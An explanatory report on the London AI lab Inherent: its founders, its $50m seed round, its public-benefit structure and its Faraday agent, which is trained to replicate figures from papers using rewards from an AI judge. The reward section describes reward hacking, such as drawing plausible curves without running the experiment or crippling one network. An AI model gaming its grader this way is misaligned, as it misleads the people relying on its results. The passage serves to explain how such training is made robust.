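# Inherent: the London AI lab, its $50m seed round and its research agent Faraday

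## What Inherent is, and the ideas needed to follow its work

Inherent is a London company that builds AI systems to do scientific research. According to Tech.eu's *London-based AI lab Inherent emerges from stealth with $50m raise*, three of its four founders, Tantum Collins, Edward Hughes and Louis Kirsch, had worked at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, and the fourth, Kaloyan Aleksiev, at Microsoft and the smaller lab Reka AI. The company announced itself at the end of May 2026 with a $50m seed round, a first substantial sale of shares to outside investors, usually before there is a product. Index Ventures, one of the two lead investors, reports that the founders chose to make it a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter obliges directors to weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' returns. Inherent published its first technical paper in August 2026.

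Inherent has used the name "Faraday" for two things. In May it meant a system still in development, in which people and self-improving AI would work together on hard scientific problems. In August, *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) used it for a language model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which Inherent trained to recreate figures from published papers. By the company's own measure, the model does this better than much larger models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Its purpose is far narrower than the planned system's, and nearly everything an outsider can check concerns the trained model.

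Both serve a larger mission. Aaron Rosenberg, a partner at the other lead investor, Radical Ventures, describes it in *The Race for Recursive Self-Improvement* as AI that "recursively self-improves to discover new knowledge". In recursive self-improvement, AI helps to build better AI, which then helps further. Whether a model that copies old figures is a step towards this depends on the tasks it does and what its makers reward it for.

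### An hour of an agent's work

A language model on its own only produces text, by working out which words are likely to follow the ones it is given. Programmers turn it into an agent by putting it in a loop where its text can trigger actions. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The software passes a user's request to the model, which returns either a reply or a "tool call", a line in a fixed format that requests an action, such as running a command or opening a file. The software carries out the action, adds the result to the running record and passes the whole record back to the model, and the loop repeats. In Faraday's case, the attempt ends when the model replies without a tool call or when time runs out.

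Programmers call the software around the model a harness. It matters because a model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and an hour of commands, error messages and file contents can fill it. If Faraday's record outgrows the window, the attempt stops and is graded as it stands.

Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are coding agents, which specialise in writing and running programs. Bolin (2026), an OpenAI engineer, writes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that Codex is designed to make reliable software changes on the user's own machine. Faraday is also an agent but, unusually, its main tool is another agent, Codex. Faraday plans and checks the work, while Codex writes the code.

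One of Inherent's tasks, for example, comes from a well-known 2012 paper on image recognition by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. A neural network consists of many small units, each of which adds up its inputs and passes the total *x* through a simple function. In a "tanh" unit, the function squeezes the total to between −1 and 1. In a "ReLU" unit, it is max(0, *x*), so negative totals become zero and positive ones stay the same. The tanh curve is nearly flat for large positive or negative totals, so small adjustments to the network barely change the unit's output, and learning slows down. The figure used in the task shows a four-layer network with ReLUs reaching 25% error on its training pictures about six times faster than the same network with tanh units.

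The agent gets the paper with that figure blacked out, the figure's caption, one hour, internet access and a one-seventh share of an H200, an Nvidia data-centre processor. In a hypothetical run, Faraday uses its first few tool calls to extract the text from the PDF and check the hardware and the time. It then plans to build two networks that are identical except for the function, train both on the same pictures, and record the error after each pass through the data. It turns this plan into instructions for Codex, which writes and runs the program. If the tanh network never gets down to 25% error, the learning rate (how big a step each adjustment takes) may be wrong for it. Faraday therefore asks for several learning rates on both networks, because tuning only one would make the comparison unfair. With fifteen minutes left, it repeats the best runs from fresh random starting points, has the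 two curves drawn, and finishes a short write-up that lists anything it shrank or simplified.

A complete attempt of this kind is called a rollout. Little of it is difficult programming. Good rollouts differ from bad ones in decisions like tuning both networks, and these decisions are hard to score.

### Rewards that a program can check, and rewards that someone must judge

Inherent trained the model with reinforcement learning, which relies on scores. The model makes several attempts at a task without being shown a correct answer. Each attempt gets a score, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make what it did in the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

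If three attempts at one task score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, training compares each score with the average of the other two. The best score is 0.3 above the others' average of 0.4, the worst is 0.3 below the others' average of 0.6, and the middle one equals the others' average. Training then makes the words and tool calls in the best attempt more probable and those in the worst less probable, while the middle attempt has no effect. Falck and colleagues make the same comparison among eight attempts per task, with some refinements.

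The result of training therefore depends on where the number comes from. A verifiable reward is one that a program can check exactly: the software passes its tests, or the answer to the sum is 408. The check costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same result for the same answer. AI companies have relied heavily on verifiable rewards, which Falck and colleagues think is one reason current agents are better at well-specified problems than at vague ones.

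A program checking the ReLU figure could measure how closely the agent's curves match the hidden original. But an agent that trained nothing and drew two plausible lines a factor of six apart would score well. An agent that ran the experiment honestly, with a smaller network and only an hour, might find that ReLUs win by a factor of three. It would lose marks even though its experiment, unlike the drawing, supports the paper's claim. One could patch the program to require proof of a training run, but would have to patch it again when an agent trained one network properly and crippled the other. Falck and colleagues conclude that replication is "inherently non-verifiable". Besides a matching plot, they want sound experimental design, faithfulness to the paper and sensible use of the time.

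So someone has to look at the whole attempt and decide how good it was, and the resulting score is a judged reward. People could do this in principle, but Faraday's training ran for 659 steps, each with ten tasks and eight attempts per task, for a total of more than 50,000 attempts. Inherent paid its human experts £150 to rank at most six attempts at one task. At that rate, human judging would have cost about £1.3m, and the training would have had to wait for the results. Inherent instead used another AI agent, which reads the code, can run it again, and scores the attempt from 0 to 1 against a written set of criteria, or rubric.

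Rewards assigned by a judge can be noisy or biased. If two attempts are equally good but the judge happens to give one 0.5 and the other 0.6, training will still push the model towards the second. Averaging several verdicts reduces this noise, but it doesn't correct a judge that is wrong in the same direction every time, for instance one that favours confident write-ups. A model in training will learn to exploit that bias. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning behaviour that raises the score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

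Falck and colleagues suspect that judged rewards may suffer less from it. They argue that a judge who looks back over the whole attempt is a moving target, unlike a fixed test. That is plausible, especially when the judge can open the code, but they present it as a hope and say that it "remains to be seen" whether it holds at scale. The only real protection is to compare the judge's verdicts with those of human experts. This comparison matters more for Faraday because the judge that supplied its training scores also marked it against its rivals.

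### AI scientists before Faraday

An "AI scientist" is an agent meant to plan experiments, run them and interpret the results itself. The idea is older than language models, and Falck and colleagues trace it to work from 1991. Recent attempts have mostly taken one of two approaches, and the difference between them is again in the rewards.

DeepMind's FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve search for programs. A language model writes many variants of a piece of code, an automatic scorer runs each one, and the system keeps the best and prompts the model to improve on them, repeating the cycle many times. In one of FunSearch's mathematical problems, the score was the number of points the program could place in a grid without any three falling on a line. The method found new results, and it suits any problem where a higher score is itself the discovery.

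This approach needs a score, though. Falck and colleagues also argue that a solution evolved to raise one score tends to be good for little else, and that hardly any of the ingredients of a great invention came from people who had that invention in mind. They support this with a book and an experiment in which people bred pictures online, not with any measurement of FunSearch or AlphaEvolve, and Inherent has an obvious interest in the conclusion. The practical objection to needing a score is stronger, because people have to build each scored problem by hand and most scientific questions have no ready-made score.

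The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI and academic colleagues presented in 2024, attempted the whole research process. It generated ideas in machine learning, wrote the code, ran the experiments and wrote the paper, and then a language model reviewed the result as a conference referee would. The system therefore relies on peer review instead of a built-in score. Falck and colleagues can easily argue against this, because referees disagree and there is little to check their judgments against when a claim is brand new.

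Replication gave Inherent a task that falls between work a simple test can mark and new research. Marking a replication takes judgement, but the judge can compare the attempt with a published result, which a reviewer of a new paper cannot do.

### Replication, and what a paper leaves out

Replicating a result means repeating the experiment to see whether the same thing happens. Science relies heavily on replication, because if only the people who first reported a finding can reproduce it, nobody else can build on it or show it to be wrong. Many published findings fail when others try to replicate them, and Falck and colleagues count machine learning among the fields with a replication crisis.

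The difficulty of replicating a paper depends on what the replicator starts with. Running the original code again shows that the code works, and can take minutes. Inherent asks its agents to work from the paper alone, which means rebuilding the experiment. In Replica, the company's set of 310 tasks, agents may not use code that others have already written for the paper.

A paper is a poor set of instructions, however. Falck and colleagues describe it as a lossy compression of the research behind it, like a photograph saved at low quality, which keeps the outline but permanently loses detail. The claim about ReLUs specifies the number of layers, the pictures and the 25% mark, but not the width of the layers, the learning rate, the number of pictures the network saw at a time or the method for setting its starting values. Any of these could turn a sixfold gap into a twofold one. Inherent's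 *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), a blog post that shares its title with the paper, points out that authors also write up what worked and leave out the negative results that led to it. Someone who wants to repeat the work has to redo much of that trial and error.

Inherent then widened the gap on purpose by limiting the agent to an hour on a slice of one processor. Many of the original experiments needed far more than that, so the agent must run a smaller version and decide what to cut. Using fewer pictures may be harmless, but using fewer training steps may remove the effect that the figure shows. Papers don't include advice on how to scale down their experiments, so the agent would have to rely on the "research taste" that Inherent talks about.

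All this makes a failed replication hard to interpret, because the original result may be false or the replicator may have guessed a missing detail wrongly. Falck and colleagues report that Faraday failed to replicate several results that they have good reason to trust, and they do not present any of its failures as evidence against a paper.

Inherent's larger bet is that filling in the gaps of someone else's experiment takes the same skill as designing a new one. Many human researchers do learn the trade that way. The company's example is Michael Faraday, after whom it named the model. By Inherent's account, a friend asked him in 1821 to review the new field of electromagnetism. He decided to repeat the published experiments himself, and along the way he found that a wire carrying a current could be made to move around a magnet, which was the first electric motor. The story also shows the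 weak point in the argument, because he discovered the motor by noticing something that was not in the papers he was checking. The rubrics in Replica give no extra marks for such a discovery, only for matching the figure, supporting the paper's claim, following its method, making an effort and not cheating.

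## The founders' research and public service before the company, 2018–2025

Edward Hughes had worked for years on the idea that an agent can learn to discover things by first copying others. He was a researcher at DeepMind by 2018 and stayed until at least mid-2024, according to the affiliations on his papers. Louis Kirsch did his doctorate on machines that work out their own methods of learning. Tantum Collins knew organisations and government, and Kaloyan Aleksiev knew the computing systems that run large models.

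### Agents that affect one another

Agents that learn in the same world, each pursuing its own reward, often fail to coordinate. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) tried rewarding agents for influencing each other. Hughes was one of the eight authors. The team used two simple video games, Cleanup and Harvest, in which agents earn points by collecting apples. Greedy agents gain in the short run, but every agent collects more if they all cooperate.

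An agent's reward at each moment became *r* = α*e* + β*c*, where *e* is the reward from apples, *c* is the agent's influence, and α and β are their weights. Influence is how far the agent's actual move shifts the probabilities of a neighbour's actions from their average across all the moves the agent might have made. The shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is zero when they are the same.

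Suppose a yellow agent goes up with probability 0.9 when a purple agent moves and 0.1 when it stands still. Purple does each half the time, so yellow goes up half the time overall. When purple moves, purple earns 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If yellow ignored purple, the sum would be zero.

In one recorded game of Cleanup, this reward produced a kind of signalling. The purple agent moved only when it was going after an apple, so a neighbour that couldn't see the apple could tell that there was one. In both games, groups with the influence reward eventually collected more than groups without it, and in Harvest the groups without it hardly learned at all. Jaques and colleagues concede that influence can be unhelpful, since one agent can affect another by getting in its way. They therefore tried rewarding influence through a separate message channel, where a listener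 trying only to collect apples can ignore useless messages. Later papers, including *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents* (2021), continued to study rewards of this kind, but Faraday's training doesn't include one.

Hughes and Collins first met through research on cooperation, according to Index Ventures. Both co-wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a long research agenda for the subject. It covers how AI research can help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. The eight co-authors thought the field had concentrated too much on making single agents clever.

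The agenda names four abilities that cooperation needs, and self-driving cars illustrate all of them. A car needs to understand others, for example whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed it. It needs to communicate, which includes recognising a police officer's wave. It may need to make commitments, because another driver might let it cut across only if it will keep moving and not settle in the lane. Drivers also need institutions, such as a well-chosen congestion charge. The same needs arise between countries in a pandemic, when a government that has promised to share supplies comes under pressure to keep them.

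Dafoe and colleagues also warn that these abilities can cause harm. A group that cooperates well can shut others out, and some of the skills involved are close to those used in coercion, since an agent that can make believable promises can also make believable threats.

The agenda reports no experiments, and Inherent's August model reflects little of it. Faraday gives Codex instructions, but the two don't negotiate, and the rubrics score the replication, not the collaboration. The system Inherent announced in May, in which people and AI would work together, is closer to what Hughes and Collins wrote about in 2020.

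### From copying to experimenting

*Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023) reports Hughes's most relevant experiment for Inherent's bet on replication. The researchers wanted an agent that could watch someone do a task, remember it and carry on alone. Cultural transmission is the passing of knowledge from one individual to another. Hughes also works as a choral conductor, which Index Ventures says has informed the research on culture in AI systems.

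The agent moves around a simulated landscape with several coloured spheres, which it must visit in a hidden, repeating order. It gains a point for each correct sphere and loses one for each mistake. Either direction round the circuit counts, so with *n* spheres the chance of guessing a right order is 2/(*n* − 1)!, or one in twelve for five spheres. During training, an "expert" bot programmed with the order comes and goes. The agent is rewarded only for visiting the right spheres, not for copying the expert. It has a memory, and it is also trained to predict where the expert is, which teaches it to attend to the expert.

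The researchers measured transmission with this formula:

CT = ½ (*A*_full − *A*_solo)/*E* + ½ (*A*_half − *A*_solo)/*E*

Here *E* is the expert's score, and the three *A*s are the agent's scores with the expert present throughout, absent throughout, and present for only the first half. Suppose the expert scores 10 and the agent scores 0 alone. If the agent only follows the expert, it scores 10 when the expert stays throughout and 5 when the expert leaves halfway, so CT is 0.75. If the agent remembers the route, it scores 10 both times and CT is 1. An agent that doesn't need the expert scores the same in all three cases, so its CT is 0.

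In a small world with four spheres, CT rose to 0.75 during training and then approached 1, before falling back towards 0 while the agent's score kept rising. The agent had learned to find the order by trial and error, and it then took a more efficient route than the expert, which passed through the centre of every sphere although touching the edge was enough. An agent trained without an expert never reached this stage, and in a version with five spheres it learned to avoid the spheres.

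This is the best evidence in the founders' earlier work that copying can lead to experimenting, and that trial and error alone may not. But the task was easy, because the agent had to discover which of a handful of orders earned points, and every correct step earned a point immediately. Scientists rarely have so few options to test or get feedback so quickly.

The experiment also showed a danger in copying. Over 1,000 trials, the expert demonstrated one of the two correct directions, and the agent went the same way in every circuit it completed. When the expert demonstrated a wrong route, the agent copied that too and kept following it after the expert had gone, losing points. Bhoopchand and colleagues attribute this to training with experts that were almost always right, and suggest adding unreliable ones. Replica may have a similar weakness. It consists of well-known papers, and its rubrics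 give marks for supporting each paper's claim, so if nearly all the claims are true, an agent gets little practice at finding a false one.

The test also had only one human demonstrator, a member of the research team. Other researchers have continued to use the work, and *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) cites it.

### Billions of practice tasks

Hughes was also part of the large DeepMind group behind AdA (Adaptive Agent). In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, the Adaptive Agents Team (2023) aimed to build an agent that could master an unfamiliar task within minutes, without further training. Its tasks take place in a 3D world with rules such as "when the yellow sphere is near the black cube, both vanish and a purple cube appears". Some rules are hidden, and the agent has to discover them by trial and error. It gets several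 trials of 10 to 40 seconds at each task. The world resets after each trial, but the agent keeps its memory, so it can use what it learned in earlier trials.

The world allows more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks, and the team drew a pool of 25 billion for training. Most randomly chosen tasks are too easy or too hard for the agent to learn from. The software therefore kept an archive of tasks on which it estimated the agent could still improve most, and replaced them as the agent improved.

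AdA improved with more trials on over 80% of its test tasks, none of which it had seen in training. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players, although the players complained of lag that may have lowered their scores. People could solve a few tasks that AdA couldn't, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, which rarely came up in training.

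Of the founders' earlier projects, AdA had the most direct influence on Faraday. Falck and colleagues say their approach draws inspiration from AdA and an earlier project in the same world, and they conclude from them that a vast, smooth and diverse range of tasks produces an agent that can generalise. Faraday trained on 242 tasks. That may be enough, because Faraday began as a language model that had already learned from an enormous amount of text, a great advantage over AdA, which started from nothing. The AdA experiments can't confirm this, and they suggest that more tasks help, since agents with 25 billion tasks to draw on did better than agents of the same size with 200 million.

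### A definition of open-endedness

AdA's progress slowed as it mastered its world. A system that never ran out of new things to find would be "open-ended", a term researchers had long used without agreeing on its meaning. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) formally defined a system as open-ended for an observer if what it produces is both novel and learnable.

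The system produces a series of "artifacts", which might be papers, designs or strategies in a game. After seeing the first *t* of them, the observer predicts a later one, number *T*. The loss ℓ(*t*, *T*) measures how wrong the prediction is, and 𝔼 is the average over any randomness. The system is novel if

∀*t*, ∀*T* > *t*, ∃*T′* > *T* : 𝔼[ℓ(*t*, *T′*)] > 𝔼[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

In words, if the observer stops learning at any point, there is always something further ahead that is harder to predict. The system is learnable if

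∀*T*, ∀*t* < *T*, ∀*T* > *t′* > *t* : 𝔼[ℓ(*t′*, *T*)] < 𝔼[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

That is, seeing more of the series always makes a given later item easier to predict.

The paper's informal example is a student reading a research lab's output. To put numbers on it, suppose each of the lab's papers uses all the ideas in the previous ones and adds one more, and let the student's loss be the number of unfamiliar ideas in a paper.

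| Papers read so far | Loss on paper 4 | Loss on paper 5 | Loss on paper 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The numbers rise along each row, which makes the lab's work novel, and fall down each column, which makes it learnable. If both patterns continued forever, the lab would be open-ended for that student.

Random noise on a television fails the test because once the observer has learned what static looks like, no later static is more surprising. Constantly switching the set to arbitrary new channels produces plenty of novelty, but the channels seen so far don't help predict the next one, so the series isn't learnable.

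By this definition, Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as open-ended but narrow, because it kept finding strategies that beat even people who had studied its earlier ones, but only at Go. They judge AdA to be open-ended for about a month of training. Language models trained on a fixed collection of text don't qualify, because an observer could in principle learn everything the collection contains. They argue more broadly that any superhuman intelligence must be open-ended, and that the quickest way to build one is to combine such models with methods that keep generating and testing new ideas.

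Whether a system meets the definition depends on the observer. An observer who already knew the perfect strategy for Go would never find AlphaGo's play novel. An average player would find it novel early on, but would later be unable to learn from it. So one might doubt that the definition describes an objective property of the system.

Hughes and colleagues have two replies. One is that an experiment can measure open-endedness once the observer is fixed, for instance by testing how well people predict what the system does next. This is right, but someone still has to choose the observer, whose loss function determines which features of an artifact count. A company could pick an observer that is easy to surprise. The paper requires the loss to be fixed in advance, without knowledge of the system, but this rules out only the crudest cheating.

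The other reply is that all reasonable observers might eventually agree if their predictions come close to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every explanation a computer could express and favours the shorter ones. No computer can carry it out exactly, and agreement could take a very long time. The authors leave the question open.

They say that human observers should come first in practice, partly for safety. If a system's work becomes too complex for people to understand, they can no longer guide it, and under the definition it is also no longer open-ended for them. This view is in tension with Index Ventures' hope that AI-led science will be "less legible" than today's.

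Replica isn't open-ended by this standard, because it is a fixed list of 310 published figures, and a reader who knows the papers will find nothing new in a perfect set of replications. Falck and colleagues call their results only a "stepping stone" towards agents that innovate. The definition can be used later to check whether Inherent has gone further.

### How a machine can learn a learning rule

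Kirsch worked on meta-learning: he wanted a machine to find its own rule for learning. A neural network learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, and people normally design the rule for adjusting them. The usual rule, backpropagation, works out how much each weight contributed to an error and changes it accordingly.

For example, suppose a program has to guess a hidden number, 10, starting from 0. After each guess it receives the error and adds a fraction *a* of it to the guess. With *a* = 0.1, its first three errors are 10, 9 and 8.1, a total of 27.1. With *a* = 0.5, they are 10, 5 and 2.5, a total of 17.5. An inner loop improves the guess, and an outer loop tries different values of *a* and keeps the one with the lowest total. The rule "correct half the error" still works if the hidden number changes to 40, even though the old answer of 10 is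 no longer useful.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It*, did this with about 2,400 adjustable numbers in place of one. Jürgen Schmidhuber, Kirsch's doctoral supervisor, was an early advocate of self-improving AI. They replaced every weight in a network with a tiny network that has its own memory. All the tiny networks share the same 2,400 parameters, which amount to the learning rule, while their separate memories, about 257,000 numbers in all, hold what the system has learned. Training went as follows:

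1. Fill the memories with random values, so that the system knows nothing about the task.
2. Show it a picture of a handwritten digit and let it predict which digit it is.
3. Feed the error back through the system. Each tiny network changes its memory in the way the shared parameters dictate.
4. Repeat this for 500 pictures and add up the errors.
5. Adjust the shared parameters in the direction that lowers the total, wipe the memories and start again.

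The last step used evolution strategies, a method that tries many small random variations and moves towards the ones that do well. The researchers then froze the shared parameters and gave the system new data, to see whether it could learn using only its memories.

It learned to recognise digits faster than a standard method that also saw one picture at a time. It usually got a digit right the second time it appeared, while the standard method still made mistakes after twenty pictures. More importantly, a rule trained only on digits also worked on pictures of clothing. An older design, whose rule has far more parameters than its memory has room for, did well on the digits it trained on and badly on other data. Kirsch and Schmidhuber argue that 2,400 shared numbers are too few to store answers, so they have to hold something more general.

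The two call the work "only a proof of concept". The problems were small, the system sometimes stopped improving too early, and it needs much more computation than backpropagation. It also didn't match ordinary training on large batches of data.

The outer loop also still used a human-designed method. A machine could learn that method as well, but something would then have to train that machine, and so on without end. Self-referential learning is meant to avoid this regress by letting a system change the same parameters that determine how it changes itself. Kirsch explored such systems in a doctoral thesis at the Università della Svizzera italiana, *Automating AI research* (2025). The thesis also covers learned training objectives that carried over between robot-control tasks. Another part covers transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, that shifted from memorising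 their training tasks to learning new ones in general.

The thesis opens by claiming that an AI able to improve its own learning algorithm could do all later research by itself. None of its experiments comes close to producing such a system. It ends with AI scientists built on language models, which search for better methods by reasoning in words and code rather than by making millions of small numerical adjustments. Kirsch and Hughes co-led DeepMind's AI Scientist team, according to *Inherent*, Radical Ventures' profile of the company. That team is separate from the group behind Sakana's similarly named system, which Lu, Lu and colleagues described in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (*Nature*, March 2026).

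Faraday continues only this last strand of the thesis. Falck and colleagues point out that learning algorithms that are themselves learned generally need a well-defined score to improve against, which research as a whole doesn't have. People designed Faraday's training rule, and the model doesn't change it. Inherent may return to the idea, but as of August 2026 its published work included no AI that improves how it learns.

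### Organisations, government and infrastructure

Collins worked on how institutions use AI. Founder Lodge's *Inherent* (2026) reproduces Collins's own profile, which is the fullest account of this work. At DeepMind, Collins was a research and strategy aide to the chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and later led a team called Meta-Research, which built AI tools to improve the company's scientific, organisational and strategic decisions. Inherent has a similar ambition for itself, since it treats how its staff and AI agents work together as part of its research. Collins had also written a book with the retired general Stanley McChrystal on why new technology calls for new kinds of organisation.

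From 2021 to 2025, Collins worked on AI policy in the US government, for the National Security Council and the White House's science and technology office. According to the profile, Collins helped set up the AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and co-wrote the country's first national security memorandum on AI.

Radical Ventures says that Collins spent "nearly a decade" at DeepMind before the White House, but the profile dates Collins's work on AI from 2016 and the government job from 2021, which leaves about five years at most. The 2020 paper on cooperative AI lists DeepMind as Collins's employer, which is consistent with the shorter period.

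Aleksiev's earlier work left less of a public record. Radical Ventures describes Aleksiev as one of the first machine-learning engineers at Reka AI, building systems for inference (running a trained model to get answers from it). Aleksiev had also worked at Microsoft. Inherent's August paper names Aleksiev as infrastructure lead, an important role because Faraday's training involved more than 50,000 attempts of up to an hour each, which would take as long as six years if run one after another.

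The four most likely founded Inherent between Collins's departure from government, some time in 2025, and the company's announcement of its seed round in May 2026. Neither lead investor's profile gives a founding date, and the date on Founder Lodge, 2 June 2026, belongs to its entry for the seed round.

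## The $50m seed round of May 2026

Inherent announced its founders, plan and first funding together in the last week of May 2026. The Next Web's *Ex-DeepMind researchers raised $50M to build AI* (2026) puts the launch on a Wednesday, which was 27 May. Collins posted about it on the 28th, trade publications followed on the 29th, and Index Ventures' post is dated the 31st. Wednesday is the most likely date, since the later posts and articles were probably reporting something that had already happened. It also fits *INHERENT Trademark*, which records that the company applied to protect its name in the United States on 26 May. The investors may have signed weeks earlier, but nobody has published that date.

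Inherent raised $50m, or £37.2m at the exchange rate in UKTN's *London-based AI lab Inherent emerges from stealth with £40m raise*. The headline rounds this up to £40m. Tech.eu's funding database lists the round at €42.9m.

Index and Radical Ventures both call the round a seed investment, and Index says that the two led it together. "Seed" is also the better description because in May Inherent had no product on sale and had published no results. Some accounts get the type of round wrong. raising.fi's *Inherent Secures $50 Million to Advance AI-Native Science* (2026) calls it a Series A, the share sale that normally follows a seed round once a company has something to show. It also says that Index led the round and Radical only took part.

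### The investors and the adviser

Index is a large venture capital firm with a long history in London, and Radical is a Canadian one that specialises in AI. Radical had already invested in Reka AI, where Aleksiev, one of Inherent's founders, used to work. Rosenberg mentions this link when explaining why Radical likes the team.

Chowdhry's *Inherent Raises $50 Million Seed Round To Build AI Agents* has the fullest list of the other backers, with five more funds and seven individuals. The best-known fund is NVentures, the venture arm of Nvidia. Inherent uses Nvidia's processors and will spend some of the $50m on buying or renting them, so Nvidia stands to gain from those sales as well as from its stake.

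Several of the individuals have worked on the same problems as the founders. Jakob Foerster, an Oxford researcher, wrote with Hughes about the cooperative card game Hanabi. Max Jaderberg worked at DeepMind on the project that came before AdA, the agent trained on billions of practice tasks, and then went to the drug-design company Isomorphic Labs. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, argued in a 2025 essay that AI was turning into an excellent student who never questions the textbook. Inherent makes a similar complaint about current models. The others are David Luan, who co-founded the AI agent company Adept, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and the technology investors Charlie Songhurst and Mike Chalfen.

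These people can judge the research better than most investors can. But some of them move in the same professional circles as the founders, so their support is weaker evidence than support from strangers would be.

The four smaller funds are Ex/Ante, Metaplanet, Macroscopic Ventures and Mythos Ventures, all with interests beyond profit. Macroscopic comes closest to having AI safety as a purpose, since it makes grants as well as investments and wants to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Ex/Ante backs technology meant to protect people's privacy and control over their own lives, and Mythos looks for companies that might help society cope with powerful AI.

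Metaplanet belongs to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has spent years funding work on the danger AI could pose to humanity. Its other investments include Sequent, a London startup that raised $2.2m. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* that Sequent's AI tool searches for mathematical proofs that software obeys its safety rules. As that headline suggests, Tallinn also led an early investment in Anthropic, which now builds some of the world's most capable models. An investor can worry about AI and still fund frontier work, so the presence of these funds is weak evidence of how cautious Inherent will be.

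Matt Clifford advises the company. Clifford co-founded Entrepreneurs First, which helps people start technology companies, and used to advise the British prime minister on AI. UKTN counts Clifford among the firm's backers, which could suggest an investment, but the role is probably only advisory. Chowdhry lists Clifford separately from the investors, and Index and Tech.eu mention only an advisory role.

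Inherent hasn't published its valuation, the size of each investor's stake or who sits on its board. The valuation would show how much of the company the founders gave up. The company was worth $250m after the deal if the investors received 20% of the shares for their $50m, or $500m if they received 10%. The board matters even more, because directors decide what to do when the company's public purpose conflicts with its investors' interests.

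### What a public benefit corporation has to do

Collins explained the choice of legal form on Radical's podcast. According to Radical Ventures' summary, Collins wants legal room to put fairness in the company's decisions and the daily experience of its staff ahead of shareholders' interests. Collins cited the Industrial Revolution and the gig economy as warnings, because both made work more efficient but worse for many of the people doing it.

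This aim is more modest than the form might suggest, and it concerns working conditions at least as much as AI's effects on the world. It also fits oddly with another of Collins's ideas, that every employee should be ready to come in on a Monday and find the reporting lines completely changed. Some people would enjoy that, but others would feel it made their work worse.

The best-known version of the public benefit corporation is in the law of Delaware, the US state where a large share of American startups register. The company's charter must name at least one specific benefit, and its directors must also balance the interests of anyone else whom the company's conduct materially affects. At least every two years, the company must send its shareholders a statement on its progress, but it doesn't have to show this to anyone else.

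Suppose a drug company offered Inherent $100m for exclusive use of its AI, while a group of universities offered $20m for access that others could share. The directors of an ordinary company would find it hard to justify taking the $20m. Directors of a public benefit corporation could justify it by pointing to the public benefit named in the charter. But they could also accept the $100m, on the grounds that the money would pay for more research. A Delaware court would let either decision stand if the directors were well informed, had no personal interest in the outcome, and reached a conclusion that some person of sound judgement could approve.

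Enforcement is weak as well. Only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty, and in a private company the plaintiffs must together hold at least 2% of the shares. Scientists, patients and the general public cannot sue, even when the charter names them as beneficiaries. At a valuation of $250m, someone who had invested $250,000 would own 0.1% of Inherent and would need nineteen others with equal stakes to bring a case. The large investors could sue easily, but they are the least likely to object to the company putting too much weight on profit.

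A company can also stop being a public benefit corporation. Delaware has required only a simple majority of shareholder votes for this since 2020, when it dropped a stricter requirement. Elon Musk's xAI started out as a Nevada benefit corporation and gave up the status in 2024. Outsiders don't know who holds the votes at Inherent, so they can't tell how secure its purpose is.

The wording of the purpose matters too, and Inherent hasn't publicised its own. Such a clause can be very broad. Anthropic's 2021 charter, quoted by Willison (2026), commits the company to developing advanced AI responsibly for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". A company could probably defend almost any product under those words. Willison also points out that Anthropic, unlike a non-profit, doesn't have to file public documents with the US tax authority every year. The charter came to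 light because the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman obtained copies from the State of Delaware.

Someone could do the same for Inherent, but would first need to know where to ask. British company law has no form called a public benefit corporation. The applicant for the US trademark is "Inherent Laboratories Ltd.", with an address in Altrincham, near Manchester, and "Ltd." is the usual ending for a British private company's name. There are two likely explanations. The British company may have an American parent, perhaps in Delaware, as is common for startups that raise money from American funds. That would make the term "public benefit corporation" literally correct. Or the British company may have written a public purpose into its articles of association, which set its internal rules, and used the American term to describe itself.

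The difference would matter in a dispute. By default, British directors must promote the success of the company for the benefit of its shareholders, while considering employees, the community and the environment. A company can give itself other purposes in its articles, and its directors then have to pursue those. Changing the articles normally takes 75% of the votes cast, so a British version might be harder to undo than a Delaware one. Britain also has a stricter form, the community interest company, which has a regulator and limits on payouts to shareholders. Those limits would put off most venture capital firms.

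Inherent follows Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies whose models it measures itself against, in being a public benefit corporation. OpenAI moved its commercial business into one in October 2025. The Next Web calls the structure "unusual for a venture-backed AI lab", which may be true of small labs.

### A large seed round, but a small one for an AI lab

The Next Web also says that the round was "among Europe's largest AI stealth-to-launch rounds in 2026", but it gives no ranking. It compares Inherent's $50m with the revenues of three other European companies, Peec AI, Lovable and Mistral, rather than with other funding rounds, so the comparison doesn't support the claim.

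Other companies' first rounds are a better test. The table also includes one later-stage round, by Orbital Industries, because that company raised the same amount in the same month.

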